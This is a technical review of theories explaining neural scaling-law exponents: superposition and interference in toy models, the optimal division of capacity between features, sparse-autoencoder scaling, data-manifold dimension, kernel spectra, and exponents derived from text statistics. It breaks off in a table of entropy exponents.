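With n features in m dimensions, the error one feature causes in another's readout is proportional to their squared overlap, which is about 1/m. It doesn't follow that the loss is about 1/m, because each feature disturbs the readouts of all n − 1 others, and those errors add up. The squared overlaps for one feature sum to at least n/m − 1 on average, which is about 101 for 10,240 features and 100 dimensions.

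If one feature is present at strength 1, a linear readout along the same directions therefore gives the right value for that feature and squared errors totalling 101 for the others. A network that always output zero would have a squared error of 1. Shi and colleagues show that, for independent features of equal variance, even the best possible linear readout loses a fraction (n − m)/n of the variance. That is 99% here, the same as if the network represented 100 features and ignored the rest.

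Strong superposition is worthwhile, then, only if the ReLU and the bias remove nearly all the interference. For the loss to fall as 1/m, the interference they leave and the loss added by removing the rest must both fall as 1/m.

The ReLU alone removes the negative readings, about half of the total, and a negative bias removes small positive ones. If every output has a bias of −c/√m, any interference below c/√m disappears. The bias also makes the reading for each feature that is present too low by c/√m, a squared error of c²/m. This error affects only the few features present in an example, while the bias suppresses interference in thousands of outputs.

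A rough calculation shows how well this works. Take 10,240 random directions in 100 dimensions, with one feature present at strength 1, and treat the overlaps as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared errors are:

| Bias | Remaining interference | Error on the feature present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 0.01 | 7.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
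| −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| −0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

At a bias of −0.3, which is −3/√m, the total error is 0.11. This is about 900 times smaller than the error of the linear readout and nine times smaller than that of a network that outputs only zeros. Most of the remaining error comes from the bias itself. Doubling the number of dimensions would shrink the overlaps by a factor of √2. The bias could then shrink by the same factor, which would halve the error it causes.

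The multiple c depends only weakly on the number of features. Among n random directions, the largest squared overlap with a given one is of order (ln n)/m, so the bias needed to suppress it grows only as √(ln n). This estimate also reconciles the 1/m fall in error with the common claim that a space can store exponentially many features. The error falls as 1/m when the network widens with n fixed, whereas n can be as large as e^(εm) if (ln n)/m only has to stay below a fixed tolerance ε. Liu and colleagues made this point in the slides for their conference talk.

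Overlaps of equal size help because the bias has to be strong enough to cancel the largest ones. If all overlaps had magnitude 1/√m, a bias of −2/√m would remove all the interference that a single feature can cause, even at the maximum strength of 2. This bias would add a squared error of at most 4/m, or 0.04 in 100 dimensions. A few unusually large overlaps would require a stronger bias or let some interference through. Rows longer than 1 can offset part of the error from the bias because they raise the reading of a feature that is present. This may be one reason the trained rows of frequent features are slightly too long.

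When two features occur together, the bias can't remove the interference between them, because both readings are well above zero. The overlap shifts each reading directly, and the squared error is again about 1/m. With k features present at once, the typical disturbance in each reading grows to about √(k/m). This is as large as the signal once k is comparable to m, so the filter works only while k is well below m.

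These calculations make a loss of order 1/m plausible for features of similar frequency, but they show only that some arrangement achieves it, and the best arrangement could have a lower loss. Liu and colleagues give the exact loss for the simplest case, in which every example contains exactly one feature, but report that they could not find the W and b that minimize it. They argue only that the rows should have lengths near 1, that the overlaps should be as small as possible, and that the biases should be slightly negative and of the same order as the overlaps. Their account of strong superposition therefore rests partly on geometry and partly on what their trained networks looked like. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which generalizes their theory, Cowsik and colleagues derived the loss for very large systems in 2025 by assuming that the solution treats all features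 alike, which is a much less natural assumption when some features are more common than others.

### Experiments with known frequencies

Liu and colleagues first trained networks on 10,240 features with eight widths from 8 to 1,024. They used three very different frequency distributions, all with E = 1. In one, frequency fell exponentially with rank, as e^(−i/400). In another, it followed a power law with s = 1.2, and in the third it fell along a straight line. Under strong superposition the exponents were:

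| Frequency distribution | α_m |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Power law, s = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Straight line | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

Under weak superposition, with γ = 0.1, only the power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss, and only over the five largest widths. For s = 1.2, an unlimited list of features without overlap would give an exponent of only 0.2. Losses were much lower under strong superposition for all three distributions, so avoiding overlap was far from the best use of the available width.

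These results call for some caution because the fits for the power law and the straight line leave out the two smallest widths, and the third exponent is about two error bars below 1. Negative γ itself pulls the rows towards length 1, so the experiment tests how loss scales in a network already in strong superposition, but doesn't explain why a language model would end up there. Insufficient training is unlikely to explain the results, though, since quadrupling either the number of training steps or the number of examples per step didn't change the final loss.

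A second experiment varied the frequencies systematically. With 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues trained networks at six widths from 10 to 100, for 17 values of s between 0 and 2 and ten values of γ. That makes 1,020 combinations. Under strong superposition, α_m stayed near 1 while s was small or moderate. For steeper frequencies it rose above 1 and came close to 2(s − 1). Together these results amount to the rule

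α_m ≈ max(1, 2(s − 1)),

where the change occurs at s = 1.5. The rule is a description of the measurements, and nobody derived it from the model. Its second branch rests on values of s between 1.5 and 2 and on widths that differ by a factor of ten. If it holds, the two regimes respond to width quite differently:

| s | α_m, weak | Growth in width that halves the loss | α_m, strong | Growth in width that halves the loss |
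|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 32 times | 1 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 times | 1 | 2 times |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 1 | 2 times | 2 | 1.4 times |

The exponent also hardly depended on how many features each example contained. At s = 1, Liu and colleagues raised E from 1 to about 7.5, the highest value that keeps the most common feature's probability from exceeding 1. The loss grew roughly in proportion to E, and α_m remained close to 1 under strong superposition. But even 7.5 features out of 1,000 is sparse, so the test provides little evidence about dense data, where dozens of features would interfere at once and a bias could no longer separate present features from absent ones.

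### When a few features dominate

Why should the exponent rise above 1 when frequencies are very unequal? Liu and colleagues offer a conjecture based on the limit of m²/2 equiangular vectors. Suppose the m²/2 most frequent features overlap so evenly that they cause almost no loss. The network squeezes all the others into a narrow range of directions, where they stay out of the way of the frequent features but overlap heavily with each other. In the worst case, extra width does nothing for a rare feature until it joins the first group. The loss is then proportional to the tail sum beyond rank m²/2, and

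L ∝ (m²)^(−(s−1)) = m^(−2(s−1)).

This gives the right exponent for steep frequencies but doesn't explain the whole rule. If the frequent features contributed a loss of A/m and the rare ones a loss of B × m^(−2(s−1)), the total at large widths would follow the term that falls more slowly. The exponent would then be the smaller of 1 and 2(s − 1), but the experiments show the larger. The observed rule requires the frequent features to contribute almost nothing when s is above 1.5, and the rare ones to stay spread out when s is below 1.5. Liu and colleagues assume the first condition for steep frequencies and describe the second as typical of flat ones, but they derive neither.

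They also ran a check that counts against the conjecture in its simple form. With 1,000 features and widths from 50 to 150, m²/2 is always larger than n, so no rare features remain outside the first group and the tail sum in the conjecture is empty. The exponent should therefore be 1 for every s. It was around 1 for s below 1.5 but rose above 1 for steeper frequencies, although not as far as 2(s − 1). The tail sum is also empty at the two largest widths in the main scan, 63 and 100, because m²/2 exceeds 1,000 once the width passes 45.

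Liu and colleagues think the true arrangement of features changes gradually with frequency. The most common features would have the smallest overlaps, and these might shrink faster than 1/m as the network widens. Common features occur in many examples, so their interference contributes more to the loss, which could therefore fall faster than the average squared overlap. Consistent with this, at large s the overlaps among the frequent features varied more than those of random vectors, while the average over all features still fell as 1/m. The network would then divide its space unequally among features, which is the starting point for theories of fractional capacity. *Emergent phases of superposition* also reports a case in which the loss exponent depends on the data because the representation adapts to unequal frequencies.

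Liu and colleagues consider an extreme case that makes the trend less surprising. As s goes to infinity, only the most common feature ever occurs, and any network with at least one dimension can represent it perfectly, with zero loss. As the data approach this limit, fewer features matter, and a little extra width removes a larger share of the remaining loss.

### Where the law should break down

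The law must fail as the width m approaches the number of features n, because at m = n every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, and interference disappears. The Welch bound suggests how interference might fall as the width nears this point. It puts the lowest possible average of the squared overlaps at about (1/m) × (1 − m/n), which is 10% below 1/m at m = n/10 and half of 1/m at m = n/2. On logarithmic axes the slope of this average is −1/(1 − m/n), which steepens from about −1 at small m/n to −1.11 at m = n/10 and −2 at m = n/2. The loss need not follow this average exactly, especially after the bias has removed most of the interference, but it should bend downwards in a similar way.

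For language, where this bend falls depends on what counts as a feature. Liu and colleagues use tokens as a first approximation and predict that the loss due to limited width will depart from the power law and vanish when m reaches the vocabulary size. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 4,096, the slope of the bound would be −1.09, hard to distinguish from −1 in a fit. Liu and colleagues add that the vocabulary may be only a lower limit on the number of independent things in language, in which case the power law would continue to larger widths.

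The toy model also predicts that interference loss should fall faster with width when feature frequencies are very unequal. At s = 2, doubling the width would cut this loss to a quarter, compared with a half for flatter data. Liu and colleagues do not expect this for ordinary language, because token frequencies have an s close to 1, but they consider it possible for specialized tasks in which a few features dominate. One could test the prediction by training models of several widths on such data and comparing the exponents, preferably after estimating s from the data alone.

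Better training might reduce interference without changing the exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that designs such as nGPT, a transformer that keeps its internal vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1, perform well because they encourage superposition. By the geometric argument, this would shrink the constant in front of 1/m, so a narrow model could match a somewhat wider one, but each doubling of the width would still halve the loss.

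The theory predicts much less about data and training time. Each training step in the toy model uses a fixed number of new examples, so Liu and colleagues expect the exponents for data and steps to be equal, as they are in the quantization model. They give no formula for this exponent under strong superposition, where it would depend on how the angles between directions change during training.

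## The view that networks divide capacity between features in unequal shares

A network may be able to represent a feature roughly with a little capacity and more accurately with a lot. The optimal allocation then determines how well the network represents each feature, as well as which features it leaves out. The loss exponent can come either from the feature frequencies or from how quickly the representation of a single feature improves with capacity.

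### The best division of capacity

Suppose a network has N units of capacity and spends c_k of them on feature k, which occurs with frequency p_k. The error on that feature is 1 if it gets less than one unit and c_k^(−β) otherwise. With β = 1, halving the error takes twice the capacity; with β = 0.25, it takes 16 times as much. If β is very large, the error almost vanishes just above one unit, and the feature behaves like a skill in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, looked for the division that minimizes

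L = p_1 × error_1 + p_2 × error_2 + …, with c_1 + c_2 + … = N.

A little extra capacity for a represented feature lowers the loss at the rate β p_k c_k^(−β−1). If this marginal gain were higher for one feature than for another, moving capacity to the first would lower the loss. At the optimum, then, the marginal gains of all represented features are equal, which requires

c_k ∝ p_k^(1/(1+β)).

When β = 1, suppose 100 units of capacity are split between two features with frequencies of 0.16 and 0.01. The first is 16 times as common as the second, so it should get four times the capacity, which means 80 units for the first and 20 for the second. The loss is then 0.16/80 + 0.01/20 = 0.0025, compared with 0.0034 for either an equal split or a split in proportion to frequency. A smaller β makes the best shares more unequal. At β = 0.25, the common feature should get about nine times as much capacity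 as the rare one.

The rule doesn't determine where the list of represented features should end. The first unit of capacity brings no gain, since c^(−β) is still 1 at c = 1, so a feature should get either no capacity or enough to make up for that unit. The rarest represented feature gets the amount that maximizes the average gain per unit, (1 − c^(−β))/c. This amount is c = (1 + β)^(1/β), which is 2 for β = 1 and 2.44 for β = 0.25. Brill's derivation gives the same shares but puts the cut-off at one unit, where the feature would not yet have improved. This difference changes the number of represented features by a constant factor but does not affect the exponents.

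### Two regimes

If the frequencies follow p_k ∝ k^(−s), the shares fall as k^(−γ), where γ = s/(1 + β). What happens as N grows depends on whether the sum of these shares converges.

When γ is below 1, which means β > s − 1, the sum keeps growing as the list gets longer. The most common features take a smaller and smaller fraction of the capacity, and the number of represented features K grows in proportion to N. When γ is above 1, the sum converges. The most common features keep a fixed fraction of the capacity however large the network becomes, and K grows only as N^(1/γ), which equals N^((1+β)/s).

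Both represented features and features without capacity contribute to the loss. For a represented feature, the remaining loss p_k c_k^(−β) equals its marginal gain multiplied by c_k/β. Since all marginal gains are equal, the sum of these losses is proportional to N times the common marginal gain. At the rarest represented feature, that gain is proportional to p_K, so the sum scales as N × K^(−s). The features without capacity contribute the tail sum, which scales as K^(−(s−1)).

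If K grows in proportion to N, both parts fall as N^(−(s−1)). In the other regime K^(−s) is proportional to N^(−(1+β)), so the represented features contribute a loss that falls as N^(−β), while the tail sum falls faster. In both cases

α_N = min(β, s − 1).

The following approximate values are for s = 1.5, on a scale where a network without any capacity has a reducible loss of 1:

| β | Capacity N | Features represented | Capacity spent on the ten most common | Reducible loss |
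|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 320 | 61% | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 1,000,000 | 12,800 | 51% | 0.094 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,450 | 18% | 0.037 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 131,000 | 5% | 0.0041 |

At β = 0.25 the exponent is 0.25, so halving the loss takes 16 times the capacity. With a million units, about 93% of the remaining loss comes from features the network represents imprecisely. At β = 1 the exponent is s − 1 = 0.5, so halving the loss takes four times the capacity. About half of the remaining loss then comes from features the network doesn't represent. Between the two sizes in the table, the measured slopes would be 0.22 and 0.48, slightly below the limiting exponents.

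The approach to the limit is slowest when β is close to s − 1. When the two are equal, the loss falls as N^(−(s−1)) (ln N)^s, so a straight-line fit would give an exponent noticeably smaller than s − 1.

A loss curve with α_N = 0.35 could therefore come from s = 1.35, or from β = 0.35 with any larger s. To tell which, we need an independent estimate of how fast a network improves on a single feature.

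### Features as functions on a manifold

One possible source for β is a theory that was not originally about features. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats the whole task as approximating one smooth function. Real inputs have thousands of coordinates, but they may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension d.

Suppose a network approximates a function on a unit square by dividing the square into smaller squares of side ℓ and assigning a constant value to each. This takes ℓ^(−2) squares, or ℓ^(−d) cubes in d dimensions. Within each cube, the function differs from the constant by an amount of order ℓ, so the squared error is of order ℓ². With N cubes, the loss therefore falls as N^(−2/d). If the network instead fits a sloping plane in each cube, the difference is of order ℓ² and the squared error is of order ℓ⁴,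 so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Networks with ReLU units compute functions made of such flat pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan predict an exponent of 4/d. The reducible part of cross-entropy loss has the same exponent. In the notation above, a four-dimensional manifold would have β = 1, and a 16-dimensional one β = 0.25.

Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, because an unusually simple function may be easier to approximate than a generic one.

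To test the prediction, Sharma and Kaplan had "student" networks imitate randomly initialized "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between points in the students' final hidden layer. In d dimensions, the chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is 2^(−d), so d can be estimated from the distribution of the ratio between the two distances. Across the teachers, the measured d was almost exactly 4 divided by the loss exponent.

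Another of their experiments amounts to a small allocation problem. They added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher and trained students on the sum. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two separate dimensions, but the exponent matched the value expected from the larger dimension alone. Optimal division of capacity predicts this, because the part that improves more slowly ends up with most of the capacity and most of the loss.

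For language models the evidence is much weaker. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of 53, so the lower limit holds but the equality fails. That exponent is a slope of the total loss, so an α_N of about 0.35 is the fairer comparison, and it corresponds to only 11 dimensions. Their method of measuring dimension also tends to underestimate values above 20, so the true gap may be wider. Points taken from a single passage of 1,024 tokens gave a dimension of about 7, which they read as a sign that no single number describes the geometry of text.

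### One large manifold or many clusters

Text may be better described as many separate manifolds of different sizes. Brill derives a description of this kind from percolation theory, which studies how random connections join points into clusters.

The points in this model are all possible inputs, arranged on a high-dimensional lattice. A bond joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. A cluster of connected points is a region the network can handle with one function, so learning from some of its points helps with the rest. Brill assumes bonds occur at random, because the format of an input, such as the spelling of a word, has little to do with the structure of the world it describes.

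When the fraction of neighbouring pairs that have a bond is above a critical threshold, one giant cluster dominates the lattice, and the network has essentially one function to learn, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Below the threshold all clusters are finite, and at the threshold their sizes follow a power law. Each cluster then acts as a feature whose frequency is proportional to its size, and the network improves on it gradually, at a rate that depends on the cluster's dimension. The solution to the allocation problem determines whether β or s − 1 sets the exponent. The manifold and skills accounts are therefore two limits of one theory.

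According to percolation theory, clusters in lattices of six or more dimensions have a dimension of 4, which gives β = 1 for a ReLU network. Brill also derives s = 2, but that step looks wrong. The number of clusters of size S falls as S^(−5/2), so the share of points in clusters of at least size S falls as S^(−1/2). Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this share, which makes sizes fall as k^(−2). But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as it, which falls as S^(−3/2). Sizes would then fall only as k^(−2/3), too slowly for the tail sum to give a power law.

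The problem could not have shown up in Brill's simulations. They grow each cluster outwards from a starting point, which is equivalent to picking a random point on the lattice and taking the cluster that contains it. The simulations therefore sample clusters in proportion to their size, so the simulated data have s = 2 by construction. The allocation formula does not depend on this step, because it applies for any s above 1.

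To test that formula in simulations, Brill assigned random target values that vary gradually across each cluster and predicted them from the nearest training point, a method with β = 0.5. With 500 units of capacity, the best of 2,000 random divisions were close to the predicted optimum, and the loss over 50 simulated datasets followed the predicted curve. However, the method received each point's cluster and the full map of connections as inputs, and Brill set the division by formula. A neural network would have to discover the clusters and reach a good division through training.

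To compare the theory with language models, we must also decide what counts as a unit of capacity. If it is a parameter, Brill's numbers imply an α_N of 1, almost three times the measured 0.35. If capacity is proportional to width, they imply 0.387, because width in the Chinchilla models grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.387. This is close to the measured value, but Brill proposes that capacity is proportional to width only as a conjecture. Both predictions also ignore the logarithm that appears when β equals s − 1, as it does here. With the logarithm included, the optimal loss for s = 2 and β = 1 has a slope of about 0.82 instead of 1 between ten thousand and a million units.

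The predictions for data are more informative. A network can't choose how many examples of each feature it sees, since feature k simply turns up about D × p_k times in D examples. If the error falls as the power −β of that number, Brill finds

α_D = min(β, (s − 1)/s).

The exponents for parameters and data are equal when β is smaller than both s − 1 and (s − 1)/s. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are equal within their errors. They would imply a β of about 0.36 and an s of at least 1.6, which removes the conflict between those exponents and the pure skills account. By contrast, the exponents from the coupled fit of Videau and colleagues nearly satisfy the skills relation. Barkeshli and colleagues found an α_D well above α_N, which fits neither regime.

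Because networks improve on each feature gradually, Brill expects fewer sudden jumps in individual abilities than the quantization model predicts. When a network first represents a feature, the error falls from 1 to 1/(1 + β), which is 0.5 for β = 1 and only 0.8 for β = 0.25. The rest of the improvement comes slowly, while the network is improving on many other features too. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) treats a cluster as a tree of merged subclusters whose members share further features, so a network might learn even a single cluster in parts.

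### Full, partial and no capacity

In these calculations, capacity is an abstract quantity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it from the directions in which a layer represents its features. If W_i is the direction vector of feature i, its capacity is

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / (the sum over all j of (W_i·W_j)²).

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, or one full dimension. Two features that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each. Three features spread evenly in a plane have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. The total capacity of all features can never exceed the width m.

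Because no feature can use more than one dimension, the optimum has three kinds of features. Features with partial capacity all have the same marginal gain. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal gain stays above that level up to C_i = 1, and nothing if its marginal gain starts below that level. Scherlis and colleagues point out that this also holds for other definitions of capacity, if extra capacity never raises the loss and each permitted division can be achieved by some arrangement of vectors.

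Sharing capacity between features is worthwhile only if returns diminish, meaning that each additional unit of capacity helps a feature less than the last. If returns increase, it is best to represent some features fully and ignore the others.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out when each case occurs in a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, v_1 x_1² + v_2 x_2² + …, with fewer squaring units than features. The weight v_i measures a feature's importance. The other relevant quantity is the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Rare features have high kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally large. For κ above 3, the optimal capacity is

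C_i = ((κ − 1) v_i/λ − 2) / (κ − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is a constant that makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a full dimension if v_i exceeds λ and nothing if v_i is below 2λ/(κ − 1). For features that are present in 1% of examples, with uniformly distributed strengths, κ is 180. Features with importance between λ/90 and λ then share dimensions. At κ = 5 this range shrinks to between λ/2 and λ, and at κ = 3 or below it disappears. The network then represents the m most important features and no others, as in weak superposition.

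In this model, the interference loss for a vector of fixed length is proportional to 1/C_i − 1. While C_i is small, a feature's loss therefore falls roughly as 1/C_i, as if β were 1. Each feature's capacity is capped at one dimension, so the most important features can't absorb capacity indefinitely, as they would without the cap when β is below s − 1. A feature that takes many values, such as a position on a curved surface, could use several dimensions, but the definition counts each dimension of the input as a separate feature.

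Trained networks with six features and three units divided their capacity much as the formula predicts, but the details depend on the architecture. In Anthropic's toy model, features often formed opposite pairs and stayed close to a capacity of 1/2. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. Scherlis and colleagues gave all features the same sparsity and varied only their importance. Their work is good evidence that an optimal network can divide its capacity unequally, but they did not measure how loss scales and give no value for β.

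### New features or finer divisions of old ones

The same allocation problem arises in sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to extract features from another network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activity vector as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask whether a larger dictionary finds rarer features, as researchers would hope, or subdivides common ones instead.

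If every feature is either present or absent, one latent per feature is enough, and the loss falls as N^(−(s−1)), as in the quantization model. But some features take a continuous range of values. If the values form a circle, for instance, four latents can cover it coarsely, while 24 latents that each respond to a short arc cover it more precisely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the latents divided the circle more finely.

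To apply Brill's solution, they assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. They note that real autoencoders violate both assumptions. If β exceeds s − 1, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. Otherwise it grows only as N^((1+β)/s). With s = 1.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would find about five times as many features.

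A single feature that improves gradually with more latents can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation with s = 1.5, the most common feature improved this way, with a small β, and each of the others needed exactly one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered only about 3 million features, because the most common feature took nearly all the remaining latents.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real features. For points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts a β of 4/d, which is at least 0.5 for these spheres, so a value of β for one kind of network may not apply to another. When the strength of the feature also varied, so that the points filled a thick shell, the loss stopped falling at about two latents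 per dimension. The autoencoder had learned a positive and a negative direction along each axis and gained nothing from more latents. The three researchers consider varying strength the more realistic case, and they call this result probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

They also tried to estimate s from Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, firing frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. They read these slopes as values of s − 1 between about 0.5 and 0.7. But under their definition of the frequencies, the slopes give s, not s − 1, and values of s below 1 are too flat for either regime. They also point out that latents that split or combine features would distort the estimate.

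A more direct sign of subdivision would be many latents with nearly parallel directions. Few latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders examined had such close neighbours. Some dictionaries contained between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one dictionary inspected, these latents' neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on the image network Inception-v1 had a larger fraction of nearly parallel latents. These could be fine divisions of a common feature, or they could be duplicates, which the autoencoder's training penalty does little to discourage.

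## The view that exponents come from other properties of the data

Theories based on skills, overlapping directions or shares of capacity all assume a list of features, and nobody has such a list for language. Other theories derive the exponent from quantities that researchers can compute, such as the spectrum of a kernel or the correlations between words in a text. Most of these other theories also contain a tail sum, but its terms are not features.

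### Modes of a kernel

Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input from the values at similar training inputs. A fixed function K(x, x′), called the kernel, measures the similarity. Training an infinitely wide neural network with suitable initial weights is equivalent to kernel regression with one particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) calculates how the average error of kernel regression falls with the number of training examples D.

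They split the target function into modes. A mode φ_k is a function of the input that keeps its shape when the kernel averages it over the data:

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φ_k(x′) = λ_k φ_k(x).

The eigenvalue λ_k shows how easily the kernel learns the mode, and the ordered list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Different modes are uncorrelated over the data, so the squared error is a sum with one term per mode. For data without noise, the result of Bordelon and colleagues amounts to

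error = A × (v_1/(1 + λ_1/κ)² + v_2/(1 + λ_2/κ)² + …),

where v_k is the variance that mode k contributes to the target, A is the same for all modes, and κ is a threshold that falls as D grows. Leaving A aside, a mode with an eigenvalue ten times the threshold keeps less than 1% of its initial error, while a mode at a tenth of the threshold keeps 83%.

The threshold satisfies

D = λ_1/(λ_1 + κ) + λ_2/(λ_2 + κ) + …

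Each term is close to 1 for a mode well above the threshold and close to 0 for a mode well below it, so D examples are enough to learn roughly D modes. The remaining error is roughly the total variance of the modes beyond rank D, which is a tail sum. If both λ_k and v_k fall as k^(−s), the error falls as D^(−(s−1)). At s = 1.5, the full formula gives 1.9 times the plain tail sum, so kernel regression does worse than the best choice of D modes by a constant factor but has the same exponent.

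Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, obtained the matching result for parameters. A linear "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" that adds up a large pool of features with random weights. The student has only N features, each a fixed combination of the teacher's. With unlimited data, its loss is the part of the teacher's variance that these N features cannot reproduce. The best possible N features are the N leading modes, and they leave a loss proportional to λ_(N+1) + λ_(N+2) + … For eigenvalues that fall as k^(−s), Bahri and colleagues find

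α_N = α_D = s − 1.

They confirmed this with features from randomly initialized ReLU networks applied to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the spectrum is close to a power law. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) solves a related model that also specifies how the data are generated.

Kernel regression gives the same parameter exponent as the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, but a larger data exponent than their (s − 1)/s. In the quantization model, each example uses a single skill, so the network can't learn a rare skill until examples of it appear in the data. In kernel regression, every example carries some information about every mode, much as each equation in a linear system can involve all the unknowns. Published fits don't settle which is right, since the refitted Chinchilla law favours equal exponents and the coupled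 fit of Videau and colleagues favours the quantization model's relation.

### Derived modes and postulated skills

The kernel theory is much easier to refute because its modes and eigenvalues can be computed from a kernel and a dataset, whereas skills and their frequencies are postulated. It can also explain learning in stages. Bordelon and colleagues show that, for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, kernels of a common type learn the target's linear part first, then its quadratic part, and so on. In d dimensions, learning the part of degree l takes on the order of d^l examples. With 100 dimensions, the linear part takes about 100 examples, the quadratic part 10,000 and the cubic part a million.

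Unlike a frequency, an eigenvalue depends on the architecture as well as the data, so two networks trained on the same text could have different spectra. The exponent also depends on how the target's variance is spread over the modes. In Bahri and colleagues' model, the teacher puts equal average weight on every feature, which makes v_k proportional to λ_k. For a real task, v_k could follow a different power law, just as different skills in the quantization model could reduce the loss by different amounts.

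One of Bahri and colleagues' experiments on image networks supports the emphasis on inputs. Merging image classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed it strongly. The spectrum of a fixed kernel doesn't depend on the labels. A skills account can explain the result only if the distinctions that coarser labels make unnecessary are spread evenly over common and rare skills.

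The spectrum is also related to Sharma and Kaplan's manifold theory. If the kernel is smooth and the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, a theorem by Weyl limits how slowly the eigenvalues can fall, and s − 1 is typically proportional to 1/d. Bahri and colleagues extend the manifold theory to dataset size D, using the fact that the distance from a test point to its nearest training point shrinks as D^(−1/d). The predicted relation again held for students trained to imitate random teachers, but it was less clear for convolutional networks on standard image datasets.

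### A width exponent of 1 without interference

Bahri and colleagues distinguish these data-dependent exponents from a second kind that is always 1. If the dataset is fixed and a network of width m is already large relative to it, the network's predictions vary around those of an infinitely wide network with variance proportional to 1/m. Because the loss is a smooth function of the predictions, it exceeds its infinite-width value by order 1/m. The same argument gives an excess loss of order 1/D when a model of fixed size has plenty of data.

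Liu and colleagues attribute the width exponent of 1 to interference between features. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), any setting has both a data-dependent exponent, for the scarce resource, and an exponent of 1, for the plentiful one. Plentiful width can't explain the exponent of 1 in Liu and colleagues' toy model, because their networks received new examples at every step. But for a real network with little data, a width exponent near 1 would not by itself be evidence of interference.

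A fixed kernel is a poor model of a language model, which forms its internal features during training. For this reason, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) expect little guidance from kernel theories and look for the exponent in the text itself in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues start from the idea that more training data lets a model make use of words further back. They need two measurements.

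The first is the conditional entropy H_n, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. It falls as n grows, because additional context never hurts an ideal predictor. They assume that it approaches its limit as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−η).

The second measurement is how strongly tokens n places apart depend on each other. For every pair of tokens, take the probability that the second follows the first at distance n, and subtract the probability expected if the two were independent. These differences form a matrix. Its largest singular value, which is the strength of the strongest pattern in it, falls as n^(−χ). (Cagnetta and colleagues write γ and β for η and χ.)

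A model sees only D tokens, and any probability it estimates from them has a random error of order D^(−1/2). It can detect the dependence at distance n only if n^(−χ) exceeds this error. The furthest usable distance, or horizon, is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2χ)).

If the model makes nearly ideal use of everything within the horizon, its loss is about H_(n*), and substituting n* into the first power law gives

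L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−η/(2χ)), or α_D = η/(2χ).

For η = 0.325 and χ = 0.88, doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times the data and lowers the loss by about a fifth.

This is also a tail sum, over distance instead of rank. The reducible loss is the sum of H_(n−1) − H_n, the amount the token at distance n could reduce the loss, over all distances beyond the horizon. Each term falls as n^(−(1+η)). In the quantization model, a skill's frequency determines both how much the skill reduces the loss and how much data it takes to learn, whereas here those two quantities have separate, measurable exponents.

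Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They extracted the measured exponent from the lowest losses across several context lengths, beginning with the smallest datasets:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent η | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
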